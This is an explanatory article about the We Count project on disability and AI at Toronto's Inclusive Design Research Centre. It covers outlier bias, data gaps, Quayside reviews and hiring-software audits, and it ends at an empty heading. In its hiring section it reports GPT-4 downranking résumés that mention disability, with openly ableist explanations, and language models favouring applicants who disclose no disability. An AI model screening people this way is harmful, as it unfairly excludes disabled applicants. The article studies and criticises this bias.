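# We Count: Jutta Treviranus and the Inclusive Design Research Centre's project on disability and AI

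## Why the project was set up and what it argued, 2015–2020

We Count was a Canadian research project on how artificial intelligence treats people with disabilities. The Inclusive Design Research Centre (IDRC) at OCAD University, an art and design university in Toronto, ran it from July 2019 to March 2022. The work led to Canada's 2025 standard on accessible and equitable AI. Its principal investigator was Jutta Treviranus, who founded the IDRC in 1993 and directs it. The project dealt mainly with machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program derives its rules from examples. Treviranus argued that systems built this way work badly for anyone who differs a lot from most of the examples, and that people with disabilities are the clearest case.

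An *outlier* is a person or record far from the average of a data set; analysts often discard outliers as noise. A *data gap* is information about a group that was never collected, was removed, or is too coarse to use. The *data ecosystem* is the people, organisations and systems that produce, collect, analyse and act on data. *Co-design* is design in which the people affected help make the decisions.

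### Funding and plan

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, committed $2,903,065 to OCAD University for 1 July 2019 to 31 March 2022 through its Accessible Technology Program, which co-funds digital devices and software for people with disabilities. This was the second largest of the fifteen awards in the Government of Canada's *Accessible Technology Program project breakdown* (2019). The Fluid Project's *We Count*, a wiki page from the IDRC's open-source software community, lists a second funder, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation of California, but gives no amount.

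The department described the work it was funding as the creation of accessible software and devices for analysing and displaying data, and it expected the programme to produce affordable technology that would eventually reach the market. The project's own aims were broader. Its manager, Roberts, lists five objectives in *We Count Project*: to increase the participation of people with disabilities in the data economy, address exclusion and bias against them in data systems, ensure that they help shape how the data economy develops, increase their employment in the data industry, and make them less vulnerable to data abuse and misuse. None of the five includes a numerical target against which to check the results.

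The work plan was more definite. It had four milestones:

- July 2019 to June 2020: develop accessible processes and standards for data governance and security, meaning the rules on who may hold and use data and how they protect it.
- July 2019 to December 2021: co-design ways of dealing with accessibility problems, barriers to data science and data gaps.
- October 2019 to March 2022: address accessibility barriers in data science tools, and bias against people with disabilities in machine learning and automated decisions.
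- October 2019 to March 2022: credential and certify training in inclusive data science.

The Fluid Project also lists eighteen organisations that had "expressed interest and/or commitment", a much weaker claim than partnership. They include the Canadian Council of the Blind and the ARCH Disability Law Centre.

### The wheelchair test

Treviranus explained the reasoning behind the project in *We Count*, a recorded talk at a 2020 workshop on machine learning held by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web. She began by saying that machine learning lets organisations do what they already do, but faster and on a larger scale, so any unfairness in their current practices grows too.

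Treviranus had been alarmed by the results of a 2015 test of models that guide automated vehicles through intersections. She tested them with the unusual case of a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards, effectively but very erratically. Every model would have driven on and run the friend over. The developers told Treviranus to come back when the models had trained on more data about people in wheelchairs in intersections. When she retested the newer models, they made the same decision with greater confidence. By her account, the extra data had strengthened the prediction that people in wheelchairs move forward.

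A calculation with invented figures shows how this could happen. Suppose a program estimates the chance that the next wheelchair user will travel in the direction they face. It uses Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of forward trips observed and divides by the total number of trips plus two. Ten forward trips out of ten give 11/12, about 92%. A thousand out of a thousand give 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%. If one of the thousand trips was backwards, the estimate is still 99.8%. With more data, the program becomes more accurate about wheelchair users in general but gives a lower probability to the direction this woman travels. Including people like her in proportion to their numbers barely changes the result. To predict her direction, the program would need an input that distinguishes her, such as her posture or her path over the last few seconds, and enough examples to learn from it. Real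 driving software does track motion, so the calculation shows only that Treviranus's explanation is coherent.

It is harder to say whether the explanation is right. The talk doesn't name the models or their developers and gives no test data or confidence figures, so nobody can repeat the test from it. Treviranus (2017) told an earlier version of the story in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, about a friend called Adam, a man with cerebral palsy who pushes himself backwards with his feet, faster than most pedestrians, craning his neck to see behind him. Well-meaning strangers sometimes grab his chair at intersections and push him back to the sidewalk. Treviranus predicted in that article that automated vehicles would misunderstand people like Adam, but she didn't report a test, although, going by the talk, it had taken place two years earlier. The friend in the talk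 is a woman, so these may be two people, or Treviranus may have changed details to protect someone's privacy.

DREDF (2022), a US disability rights group, recounted a nearly identical test in a brief on automated vehicles and called such evidence anecdotal. In its version, the system also failed to recognise the woman as a person, which is a different fault from the one Treviranus described. More pictures of wheelchairs might well fix a failure to detect a wheelchair user, but they would not necessarily fix a wrong prediction about which way she will go.

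In 2018 an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Whittaker, Alper and colleagues (2019) recount the federal investigation in *Disability, Bias, and AI*. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle, then switched repeatedly between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle". The investigators also found that the system failed to recognise pedestrians outside crosswalks. Whittaker and colleagues ask whether it would have misclassified people in wheelchairs in the same way. The crash does not settle that question, but it is a documented example of the general worry that automated cars may fail to recognise unusual pedestrians.

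### From one friend to a general claim

Treviranus thought the problem extended beyond vehicles. She asked her audience to imagine everybody's needs and preferences on a scatterplot with many dimensions, which would look like a starburst. About 80% of the needs would fall in the middle 20% of the space, and the other 20% would be spread over the rest. Dots near the centre are close together because those needs are alike, and dots further out are farther apart. A system that predicts from similar cases therefore does well in the middle, worse away from it, and fails at the edge, where there are hardly any similar cases to use.

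Those proportions come from the 80/20 rule of thumb, which Treviranus traced to the economist Vilfredo Pareto's observation about land ownership in Italy. They are illustrative, not measured, so the implication that the centre is sixteen times as dense as the rest shouldn't be taken literally. The argument depends only on some people having many near neighbours in the data while others have almost none.

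Treviranus named three sources of discrimination. Data gaps arise when nobody gathers data on a group, when people leave no digital traces because they cannot get online, when collectors use a poor substitute for what they want to measure, or when analysts delete unusual records as noise. Algorithmic bias comes from the people who label and interpret data, or from biased training data. She considered the statistical method itself the deepest source, because a method that looks for the dominant pattern serves people who fit it, even with complete data and unprejudiced staff. In an early experiment, the "lawnmower of justice", the IDRC tried to change the method's reliance on the dominant pattern.

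Treviranus therefore objected to the usual remedy, the *group fairness test*, which compares how a system treats a defined group with how it treats a reference group. She argued that people with disabilities share a distance from the average but have no common marker in the data by which to define them.

Hiring shows how much a group test can miss. Under the US four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate signals possible discrimination. Take 1,000 invented applicants who go through an automated screening tool:

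| Applicants | Number | Pass rate | Number who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not disabled | 900 | 60% | 540 |
| Disabled, no trouble with the tool | 70 | 60% | 42 |
| Disabled, with many different conditions that the tool handles badly | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| All disabled applicants | 100 | 48% | 48 |

The disabled group's pass rate of 48% is exactly four-fifths of 60%, so the test doesn't flag it. Yet only six of thirty people in that group pass, a third of the ordinary rate. At 60%, eighteen would have passed. An auditor who compared those thirty with everybody else would easily see the harm, but no record marks them as a group. One uses a screen reader, another has a tremor that slows typing, and most of the conditions have only one or two applicants each, too few for a meaningful pass rate. If one fewer disabled applicant had passed, the test would have flagged the disparity, but the employer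 still wouldn't have known where the problem was.

Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US think tank, applied this point to hiring software in one of We Count's hiring webinars. According to Pereyra in *The Future of Work and Disability*, Givens said that many sellers of this software advertise their use of the four-fifths rule, and that audits based on the rule suit race and gender better than disability, because disability takes too many forms.

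More detailed records would reveal the thirty, but they also carry a privacy risk. The main way to protect personal data is to remove names and other identifiers at the source, which works when many people share the remaining details. If a travel record without a name shows someone crossing the same Toronto intersection backwards in a wheelchair each morning, any neighbour can identify that person. Treviranus added that people who must ask for special treatment trade their privacy for the service. Closing a data gap can therefore expose the people it was meant to help, because the rarity that makes them hard to predict also makes them identifiable.

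### Support and objections

Shari Trewin, who worked on accessibility at IBM, had reached much the same view two years before the talk, in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, 2018). She argued that disability differs from race or gender in fairness work because it has many dimensions, varies in intensity and often changes over time, and because people have good reason to hide it. She cites a field experiment in which job applicants who disclosed a disability in the cover letter got 26% fewer positive replies, even though the disability was unlikely to affect the work. She also argued that group tests are weak because a total can conceal harm to a subgroup, and testing every possible subgroup is impractical. Trewin cites Treviranus and later sat on We Count's advisory panel, so their agreement is not wholly independent. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*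 (Binns and Kirkham, 2021) examined the question from a legal perspective and also concluded that disability needs its own approach.

Trewin was more hopeful than Treviranus about ordinary remedies. She treated systems that interpret speech or gestures separately from systems that allocate jobs or loans. For speech and gesture systems the aim is equal accuracy, and broader training data or a specialised model can help. For jobs and loans she considered "individual fairness", the rule that similar people should get similar outcomes. An auditor can check this without knowing who is disabled, which avoids the trouble with group labels, but "similar" is hard to define. If it includes the time taken on an online test, a blind applicant delayed by a badly designed test page looks like a slow applicant. Trewin also accepted that some outliers will remain however much data developers gather, and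 wanted methods that recognise them and handle them differently.

Bennett and Keyes, in *What Is the Point of Fairness?* (2019), objected to fairness as the goal. One of their two cases is software that diagnoses autism from children's faces and behaviour. A fairness audit would find that the training data under-represents girls and children from ethnic minorities, and would recommend adding them. Bennett and Keyes reply that this does not address who has the power to diagnose, or what happens to a child after the diagnosis. Their other case is computer vision for blind people. Better recognition of more faces and objects helps the user, but it also shifts judgement from the user to a commercial device and makes surveillance technology seem more respectable.

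The objection applies in part to We Count. The project's mission was to build machine learning that would "recognize, understand and serve people with disabilities", but people are better off not being recognised by some systems. Whittaker and colleagues, whose report thanks Treviranus for edits, make the related point that adding disability categories to a data set may require more surveillance and still fail to represent people. But two of the project's five objectives, a say in how the data economy develops and protection from misuse, concern power more than accuracy. Whether better recognition helps depends on what a system is for. It helps someone whom a hiring filter wrongly rejects, but even with better training data it does not help a child whose diagnosis does more harm than good.

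### Whether more data helps

The wheelchair story might suggest a stronger conclusion, that more data makes things worse for people at the edge. Speech recognition is a way to test this, because researchers have deliberately collected a great deal of impaired speech since 2017, when Treviranus listed the failure to recognise it among the harms people could already feel.

From 2008 to 2023, the largest public collection of English recordings suitable for research on recognising impaired speech held 22 hours from 16 speakers, according to *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025). In that time, the best error rates fell threefold for people with dysarthria (speech impaired by a neurological condition) and fivefold for everyone else, so the relative gap widened. The Speech Accessibility Project, which the University of Illinois leads with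 several large technology companies, then recruited people with Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), cerebral palsy, Down syndrome and stroke. Its 2025 competition offered about 415 hours of speech from 524 people. The best entry got 8.11% of words wrong on new speakers and new sentences, against 17.82% for a strong recogniser without the extra training.

People with Parkinson's supplied 73.4% of the training speech because the project at first recruited nobody else. The five best systems cut word error rates from 16.88% to an average of 7.36% for speakers with ALS, and from 17.09% to 10.06% for those with Parkinson's. On Treviranus's account, one might expect speakers with Parkinson's to gain most, since they were the majority. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the ALS speakers in the test may have varied less. The test included too few speakers with Down syndrome, cerebral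 palsy or stroke to report their results separately.

In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) further trained a public speech recogniser on about 950 hours of speech from over 1,100 speakers. They then grouped 124 new speakers by how accurately a different, off-the-shelf recogniser transcribed them. On sentences absent from the training data, the extra training removed a fifth of character errors for the group with the most accurate transcriptions, 27% and 36% for the next two groups, and 41% for the group with the least accurate. The people farthest from typical speech gained the most, which is the opposite of what happened in the wheelchair story. But the most severe group still had 30.6% of characters wrong, down from 51.9%, and text with that many errors is hard to use. The mildest group ended at 1.9%. Results were also better on sentences from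 the training data, where new speakers had an error rate of 2.6%, compared with 6.4% on other sentences.

The kind of data matters as much as the amount. *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025) reports sharp gains from training on impaired speech, but adding recordings of the same speaker from before the illness generally brought no improvement. In *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Singh, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a recogniser only on speech from people with Parkinson's. It got 10.71% of words wrong for speakers with Parkinson's and 39.56% for eight speakers with cerebral palsy or ALS. This looks like Treviranus's point in another setting, but the experiment gives no error rate for the eight speakers before this training, so it cannot show whether the Parkinson's data helped or hurt their results.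 Severity also mattered, since the three speakers with the mildest impairments among the eight averaged under 9%.

For people with the most unusual speech, the remaining option is to collect recordings of their own voice, which can take them many hours. In *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026), one speaker read aloud for 92 hours, at home and with long breaks, to adapt a recogniser to their voice.

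These results are evidence against the strong reading of the wheelchair story, but not against a narrower one. The speech researchers recruited people whose speech the recognisers had handled badly, whereas the developers in Treviranus's account added data about wheelchair users in general, nearly all of whom presumably moved forward. Current image collections have the same weakness. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) published over 28,000 images of people with mobility aids, filmed in one Montréal parking lot with three wheelchairs. Graduate students played the wheelchair users, none of the participants relied on a mobility aid in daily life, and none of the nine categories covers a person travelling backwards. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) note that existing mobility-aid data sets label only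 the presence of a wheelchair, not its type.

People who use the same type of mobility aid also get about in different ways. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) analyses answers from 135 people about whether they could get past barriers in photographs of sidewalks. At least 80% of an aid's users agreed about a photograph in only 36 of the 260 pairings of aid and photograph.

A vehicle trained on such images might detect Treviranus's friend more reliably and still predict that she will roll in the opposite direction. The speech results suggest that footage of people who travel backwards would probably help, but that error rates would remain highest for the rarest cases. A speaker can correct a wrong transcript, but a vehicle at an intersection has to slow down when it cannot predict someone's movement, and more data does not by itself train it to do that.

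## Workshops, courses and surveys, 2019–2022

### Toronto's Quayside district

We Count's first community work also dealt with streets and sensors. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, wanted to build a "smart" district at Quayside on Toronto's waterfront, where sensors would help run traffic lights, buildings and waste collection. The company had already asked the Inclusive Design Research Centre for help with accessibility, and the centre had run design sessions with it. The We Count team described its review of the company's plan as independent of those sessions, but the centre had also helped develop accessibility guidelines for the district.

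The IDRC engaged seven people with experience of disability or other kinds of exclusion, such as precarious housing. Over two weeks in August and September 2019, each recorded five experiences of getting around the city, then worked with volunteers and staff to turn them into a story. In one story, a traveller with low vision cannot read the elevator buttons at Union Station, even though they are lit in red, and has to wait for someone else to press one. The team drew more than a hundred questions from the seven stories, merged them into 76 and searched the plan for answers.

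We Count's *A Bottom-up Evaluation of the Master Innovation and Development Plan* (2019) counts 14 of the 76 concerns as fully addressed by the plan, 45 as partly addressed and 17 as not addressed. (A caption gives 15 for the last figure, but only 17 brings the total to 76.) The plan had nothing on hoists in public washrooms, for instance, or on support during a power failure. The individual ratings are not fully reliable. The elevator story led to a question about whether displays would have adjustable contrast. The team rated this "not supported" in the body of the report and "fully supported" in the summary table.

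A second review covered the plan's digital services. *Journeys through the Master Innovation and Development Plan* (Treviranus, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) presents ten invented scenes, written with people who had experience of disability or of supporting disabled people. In one, sound sensors in an apartment building pick up the involuntary vocalisations of Alex, a young man with a cognitive disability. The police visit him about the noise. He tries to stay silent, which distresses him and makes the vocalisations worse. The sensors measure only volume and record no speech, which protects tenants' privacy but removes the information that would show why Alex is loud.

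In another scene, a mistake enters the digital income record of Arpit, who has an intellectual disability. The system instantly passes it to every agency he depends on, so his rent goes up and his benefits are at risk at the same time. A third family pays double for waste collection because a grandfather uses incontinence products. Some scenes describe helpful technology, such as a crossing signal that stays lit while a family goes back for a dropped toy, although this depends on the radar recognising the father, who rides a scooter, as a pedestrian.

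These scenes are conjecture and don't show how often such things would happen. They are more useful as cases for a developer to test, since each comes with specific questions, such as how a tenant could register an exception to the noise limit. Nobody could test them at Quayside because Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020. The City of Toronto now plans homes, shops, parks and a childcare centre on the 4.9-hectare site.

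### The call for challenges and the 2020 web scan

We Count also asked the public for problems to work on, which it called "challenges". These could include missing data, biased systems, inaccessible data tools and misuse of personal information. The Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Challenges* lists examples from collaborators. One was to share the working status of all elevators. A building manager may know that an elevator is broken, but a wheelchair user needs to know about every elevator on a route before setting out. Another was to make voice recognition work for people with dysarthric speech or unfamiliar accents. Researchers have since made progress on this problem, as described earlier.

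The IDRC planned to assemble a team for each challenge. Roberts writes that the challenges guided the project, but the IDRC has not published how many it received or solved.

In May 2020 Ali Milad and the We Count team searched the web for signs that Canadian universities, data companies and AI firms paid attention to ethics and inclusion. We Count's *Canadian Postsecondary Education and AI Ethics* brings together the three sets of results:

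| Group | Number | Ethics or bias | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| University and college AI programs | 48 | 17 required an ethics course | 3 addressed minority issues |
| Data service companies | 27 | 11 mentioned managing bias | 5 addressed inclusion or disability |
| AI firms | 40 | 16 addressed ethical concerns | 9 addressed fairness or inclusion |

The text gives the number of programs as 46 in one place and 48 in another. The share that required an ethics course is 37% if there were 46 programs and 35% if there were 48. Another 13 programs included an ethics course without requiring it.

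A scan of company websites shows only what companies say about themselves. The nine AI firms in the last row include one that made an ultrasonic detection device for people with impaired vision, one that sold motion-based monitoring of older people, and one that had appointed the musician will.i.am as an adviser on bias. None of this shows whether a firm's models treated disabled people fairly. A scan would also miss a company that tests its models carefully but doesn't advertise it. The university figures are somewhat better evidence because students must meet a published course requirement, though a course description may not show whether disability comes up in class.

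Milad notes in *Environmental Scan* that 85% of the data companies also helped clients interpret the data they bought. That makes the companies' silence on inclusion more worrying, because a client who relies on the seller's interpretation may never learn who is missing from the data.

### Webinars, badges and a workshop on sentiment analysis

The project taught mainly through free online events. The Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Events* lists a July 2020 talk by Toon Calders of the University of Antwerp on how predictions affect subgroups of a population differently, a three-part workshop that autumn on AI-powered assistive apps, and a 2021 discussion of the growing habit of measuring everything and everybody. The project also held a two-day coding workshop for children.

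People could earn badges, digital certificates for a small piece of learning or participation, and display them on sites such as LinkedIn. By April 2021 there were twelve on offer, according to the Floe Project's *AI Education Badges*, a page from the IDRC's open-education project. They fell into four types, which Spence, in *We Count Badges*, describes:

- A Learner had studied a topic.
- A Brainstormer had helped to outline a problem or possible solutions.
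- A Collaborator had taken part in a co-creation or research activity.
- A Communicator had presented findings from earlier work.

People earned a Learner badge from one of the hiring webinars by watching the recording and answering five short questions. Spence acknowledges that this type of badge involved no comprehensive assessment. These limited requirements suited people with little time or energy, but an employer could infer only that the holder had followed a webinar and written something about it. The project had promised in its work plan to "credential and certify" training in inclusive data science, and a Learner badge is weak certification. A Collaborator or Communicator badge was evidence of having done something, but not of technical skill.

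We Count had a searchable library of articles, videos and laws for independent study. The Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Resources* sorts these by topic and medium and often labels them with a reading level, such as "Intermediate" or "Expert". Some difficult papers have a second entry with a plainer overview, so that readers who don't know the mathematics can follow the argument.

Near the end of the grant, the IDRC scheduled a course of three two-hour sessions between 22 February and 22 March 2022. Small organisations and their members would build their own data set and complete a sentiment analysis, a common technique in which software sorts comments into positive, negative and neutral. A disability group could use it to sort hundreds of survey answers that nobody has time to read.

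The technique was a slightly odd choice for a project about outliers. If 190 of 200 comments on a new bus are positive and the other ten are from people who cannot get up the ramp, the analysis correctly reports 95% approval, but anyone who stops there misses those ten people. The technique is safe enough if someone then reads the negative comments, which an organisation that has built the data set itself is well placed to do.

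The IDRC's public accounts of We Count do not include attendance figures for these events, the number of badges awarded, or the number of people who found work through the project. The last omission matters most because one of the project's objectives was to increase employment in the data industry. Many recordings of the events remain online, but they do not show how many people learned anything or whether it helped them.

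### The Future of Work and Disability

Accessibility Standards Canada, the federal body that writes accessibility standards and funds research towards them, paid separately for a study group on AI in employment. The IDRC selected fourteen members through an open call, although Pereyra also gives the number as fifteen. Many members had a disability. The group included a courier, a software developer, a Deaf actor, a university human resources coordinator and the accessibility lead of Microsoft Canada.

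The IDRC had planned a few days of in-person discussion but held eight online sessions instead because of the pandemic. For each of three topics, the group heard invited speakers in a public webinar, then worked through a related problem a week later. The members also revised and added to the report, which appeared in May 2021.

Sawhney and Harnum (2021) conclude in *Future of Work and Disability* that AI cannot be cleanly separated from older barriers to employment. A perfectly fair algorithm is of little use to an applicant who cannot submit the form because the website is inaccessible, or whose prospective manager assumes a disabled person cannot do the job. Members considered employers' attitudes the greatest barrier.

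The report is strongest on particular cases. One hiring test asked candidates to click on the side of an image with more yellow dots. It was meant to measure speed and accuracy, but it also measured colour vision and mouse control. Software that monitors candidates during a test may classify a blind person as inattentive because of their eye movements, or a support worker's presence as suspicious. In an exercise on software that rates employees by the speed and tone of their messages, members proposed that employers give more weight to results and agree individual measures with each worker as part of an accommodation plan.

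The group also examined nugget.ai, a start-up that measures job skills. Its staff explained how they identify the skills a job needs, test candidates and recommend some of them to the employer. Members questioned the first step in particular. If an employer lists "clear speech" or a driver's licence as essential, even an accurate test will exclude people who could do the work in another way. Members liked that the company presented candidates in several groups, because an employer would then see people who lacked a listed requirement but had other strengths.

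A harder problem was how to check hiring software for bias against people who may not want to disclose a disability. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who had explained the weakness of the four-fifths rule, suggested a cooperative whose members would volunteer their data to a trusted third party for audits. A common safeguard for such data is k-anonymity, which requires each record to share its identifying details with at least k − 1 others. If k is five and only one applicant has a certain condition, the data holder must make the description vaguer or delete the record. Either step protects the applicant but hides the case the auditor needs to see. The group asked for plain explanations and for each person's right to view, change and withdraw their data. These measures would make the cooperative more trustworthy but would not remove the trade-off. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York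 University, suggested testing the software with generated data instead, so no real applicant would need to disclose anything.

The recommendations rest on three principles: disclose how employment technology works, involve disabled people in its design, and protect human rights while supporting innovation. Sawhney and Harnum want employers to use their buying power to demand accessible systems and to have disabled people evaluate the systems already in use. They want governments to require enough disclosure for independent assessors to judge a system's effect on disabled people. Governments should also, in their view, require universities and colleges that teach AI to cover transparency and inclusion, which would address the gap Milad had found the year before. They recommend that developers involve disabled people from the earliest stage, and that disabled people and their allies keep advocating,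 including through lawsuits, and help create better data.

Sawhney and Harnum call these recommendations preliminary, and most lack the detail a regulator would need. The call for independent assessment is the most valuable, because the report criticizes existing law for relying on individuals who know their rights and can afford to pursue them. An assessor could find a fault before anyone had to sue. The report's factual basis is weaker. The group collected experiences and expert opinion, which are good for discovering how a system might fail, but it did not test any hiring software to measure how often it fails.

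### Evidence from very small groups

In October and November 2021 the IDRC held sessions on how a very small group can prove that something harms it, a question that had run through all this work. Roberts describes the case that prompted the sessions in *Designing Proof and Evidence with Minorities and Outlier Data*. The Vulnerable Persons Secretariat, a disability organisation, argued that Bill C-7, which changed Canada's law on medical assistance in dying, would harm disabled people. The organisation had personal accounts and research from other countries, but could not meet the demand for statistical proof.

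The difficulty is partly arithmetical. If 5 people in a random sample of 20 report a harm, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 49%. If 500 in a sample of 2,000 report it, the interval is 23% to 27%. The observed rate is 25% in both cases, but an official can easily dismiss the first result as inconclusive. If the 20 people are the whole group, though, there is no larger population to estimate, and exactly a quarter of them were harmed. One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm can occur, though statistics may still be needed to establish the cause or predict what will happen to others.

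Participants met on 19 and 26 October and 2 November and worked in three small groups, according to the Fluid Project's *Designing Proof and Evidence*. They began with truths about their own lives that others had ignored, moved on to the barriers that keep such experience from counting as evidence, and ended by planning first steps. Their proposals included creating a handbook of types of evidence for researchers and policymakers, and letting communities control data about themselves, following the First Nations principles of ownership, control, access and possession. Participants also wanted to work with Statistics Canada and to recover surveys that organisations had carried out but never released.

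The Fluid Project acknowledges that three sessions were not enough for the problem. The participants wanted a permanent working group, but in their notes they were still asking who would set it up, and they listed time and money among the obstacles. The handbook was a promising idea, but to persuade a sceptical official it would have to explain how to tell a strong personal account from a weak one, which the proposals do not do.

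### Synthetic résumés and later tests of hiring software

In March 2022 the IDRC took up Stoyanovich's idea of testing hiring software with *synthetic data*, invented records that resemble real ones. For *Disability Bias in AI-Powered Hiring Tools*, it invited people who had faced barriers to employment because of a disability to create résumés and cover letters. They would create the résumés on 23 March, basing them on real ones, and the cover letters on 30 March, the day before the federal grant ended. The sessions took four hours in all, and participants received badges.

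We Count shared this work with another IDRC project, Optimizing Diversity with Disability (ODD), supported by Microsoft and the Kessler Foundation, a US disability charity. For ODD, the IDRC planned to combine the invented applicants with employment data from companies such as LinkedIn, run them through the filters in LinkedIn's recruiting software, and count how many applicants with disabilities the software selected. The IDRC needed LinkedIn's help with both the data and the test environment.

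The ODD project does not appear to have published any results, and its page sets out only the plan. The title of Sawhney's later article, *Disability Bias in AI-Powered Hiring Tools Co-Design*, suggests a follow-up, but the article describes workshops for a different project, in which people imagined workplaces without technological barriers. The IDRC writes on the ODD page that its earlier work had shown AI hiring tools "filtering out highly qualified candidates with disabilities". The study group's report contains plausible accounts of how this could happen, but no test that demonstrates it.

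The planned count would have been hard to interpret on its own. If the software chose fewer of the disabled applicants, the cause could have been bias or another difference between the résumés. Researchers usually deal with this by comparing two résumés that differ in only one feature.

In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024), University of Washington researchers tested GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model. They asked it to rank a résumé against the same résumé with four additions related to disability: a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel presentation and a membership. GPT-4 tended to rank the résumé with the additions lower. The size of the bias varied by disability, and some of the model's explanations were openly ableist. When the researchers added written instructions against ableism, the bias fell for all but one of the disabilities they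 tested, according to the University of Washington (2024), so an employer could not rely on such instructions to reduce bias for every disabled applicant.

A year later, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested the disability disclosure question that many employers put on application forms. They gave language models candidates with the same gender, race, qualifications and experience. The models consistently favoured candidates who said they had no disability, even over those who declined to answer. An employer can fairly easily prevent this by withholding the answer from the model, but a model can still infer disability from other parts of an application.

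Findings about one model may not hold for the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models from three years of releases for racial bias, using 24,024 paired postings for each, and found that the direction of the bias had reversed between generations. The GPT-4 result therefore cannot be used to describe current models without a new test, though the study doesn't show that disability bias has reversed or disappeared. Disability has received less attention than race, and *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) still describes disability bias in AI hiring as underexamined.

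There is also some evidence that AI can help. *From bias to balance* (Recouvreur, 2026) reports a Macquarie Business School study of human resources professionals in which AI designed to promote inclusion reduced disability discrimination in recruitment scenarios. The study group had hoped for tools of this kind. Because the AI was designed for inclusion, the result is only weak evidence about ordinary screening products.

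The IDRC's résumés could still add something to this research. GPT-4's two candidates had the same career, as did those of Kamruzzaman and Kim, because a paired test must hold careers constant to isolate the effect of a disability label. Such a test cannot detect the harm that Treviranus and the study group worried about most, which is that software rejects people because disability has given them an unusual career. The ODD team wanted to collect this kind of "unusual but justifiable evidence of skill". To test for this harm, researchers would need pairs of candidates with equal ability and different histories, and someone would have to judge independently that their abilities were equal.

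In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California case against a large supplier of hiring software, the plaintiff alleges discrimination based on disability, age and race. *The hidden disability bias in AI-powered recruitment* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, reports that he was rejected for more than a hundred jobs and that the case was still in progress in May 2026. In June a federal judge ruled that Workday must face class-action claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and older workers. These claims remain allegations, and the number of rejections alone cannot show why he was turned down.

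A University of Washington project that runs until 2029 may provide better evidence. CREATE's *Bias in AI-Enhanced Hiring Systems* describes a randomised simulation to test how race, gender and disability interact and which remedies work. The researchers then plan to build a tool that estimates bias and suggests changes to an applicant's materials, and to follow disabled job seekers over time to see whether the tool helps them.

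## The tools the project built, 2020–2022

We Count's developers also wrote software, most of it small and experimental. Some of it was based on Treviranus's complaint that statistical methods serve typical people best, and the rest dealt with who controls data and who can work with it.

### The lawnmower of justice

Treviranus described the lawnmower experiment only briefly in the 2020 talk, calling it "a very early model". On a bell curve, typical records form a hump in the middle and unusual ones lie in the thin tails. The IDRC tried cutting the top off the hump so that people would gain no advantage from being like everyone else and the learning model would have to account for the unusual records.

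Wu, in *AI and the Systematic Marginalization of People with Disabilities*, a guest lecture for a course on AI ethics, interprets the lawnmower as downsampling. Before training, a developer discards some records from the crowded parts of the data set. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has 910 records of wheelchair users crossing a road and keeps only 50 of those who move forwards:

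| | All records | Forward records capped at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving forwards | 900 | 50 |
| Moving backwards | 10 | 10 |
| Backward share of the data | 1.1% | 16.7% |
| Accuracy of always predicting "forwards" | 98.9% | 83.3% |

Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error. With all the records, a model that always predicts "forwards" is wrong 1.1% of the time, so a subtler rule can reduce the error only slightly. After the cut, the same model is wrong 16.7% of the time, and training will favour a rule that distinguishes the two groups, perhaps by posture.

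The cut removes 850 records, some of which may have shown useful things like crossings in the rain or at night. It also gives errors in the rare records more weight. One mislabelled record among the ten makes up 0.1% of the full data but 1.7% of the capped data. The developer could instead keep everything and count each backward record eighteen times, which also gives a share of 16.7%, but the error would then count eighteen times too. Either way, the model will tend to treat backward travel as about fifteen times as common as it was in the original records. That may be acceptable for a car programmed to brake in uncertain cases, but not for a planner who wants to know how many people travel backwards.

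The cut also doesn't add any information about the ten people. Trewin warned that including outliers makes learning harder and can produce a complicated model that overfits, meaning it fits quirks of the training examples that don't hold for anyone else. With only ten examples, a model could easily learn an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of somebody's coat.

The developer must also know which records to cut. That is easy in this example because every record includes a direction, but Treviranus argued that people at the edge have no common marker. A developer could instead count each record's near neighbours, though the count depends on which features are compared. If the comparison used only speed and type of chair, a woman who travels backwards might look ordinary, and the lawnmower could remove her record.

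In Scullion's podcast episode *Dr. Jutta Treviranus* (2026), Treviranus dated the wheelchair test to 2013 instead of 2015. She added that some of the developers had oversampled the additional data on wheelchair users, but their models still drove on. The example above suggests why, since doubling all 910 records leaves the backward share at 1.1%.

Wu credits the lawnmower to an earlier essay by Treviranus, *Sidewalk Toronto and Why Smarter is Not Better*. Neither the talk nor Wu's lecture includes a data set, an algorithm or error rates, and the IDRC does not appear to have published a test of the method. Treviranus said in the talk that systems that value the edge had proved better at adapting to change, detecting risk and transferring to new settings, but this is a hypothesis without a comparison of the same model trained with and without the cut.

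In the 2026 interview, Treviranus described a related idea, "inverting the AI". Hiring software would search for skills that a company lacks instead of applicants who resemble its successful employees. Downsampling cannot change what the software searches for. If the aim is to find people like the current staff, a better-balanced set of applicants will not make the software rate an unusual applicant more highly.

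### The inverted word cloud

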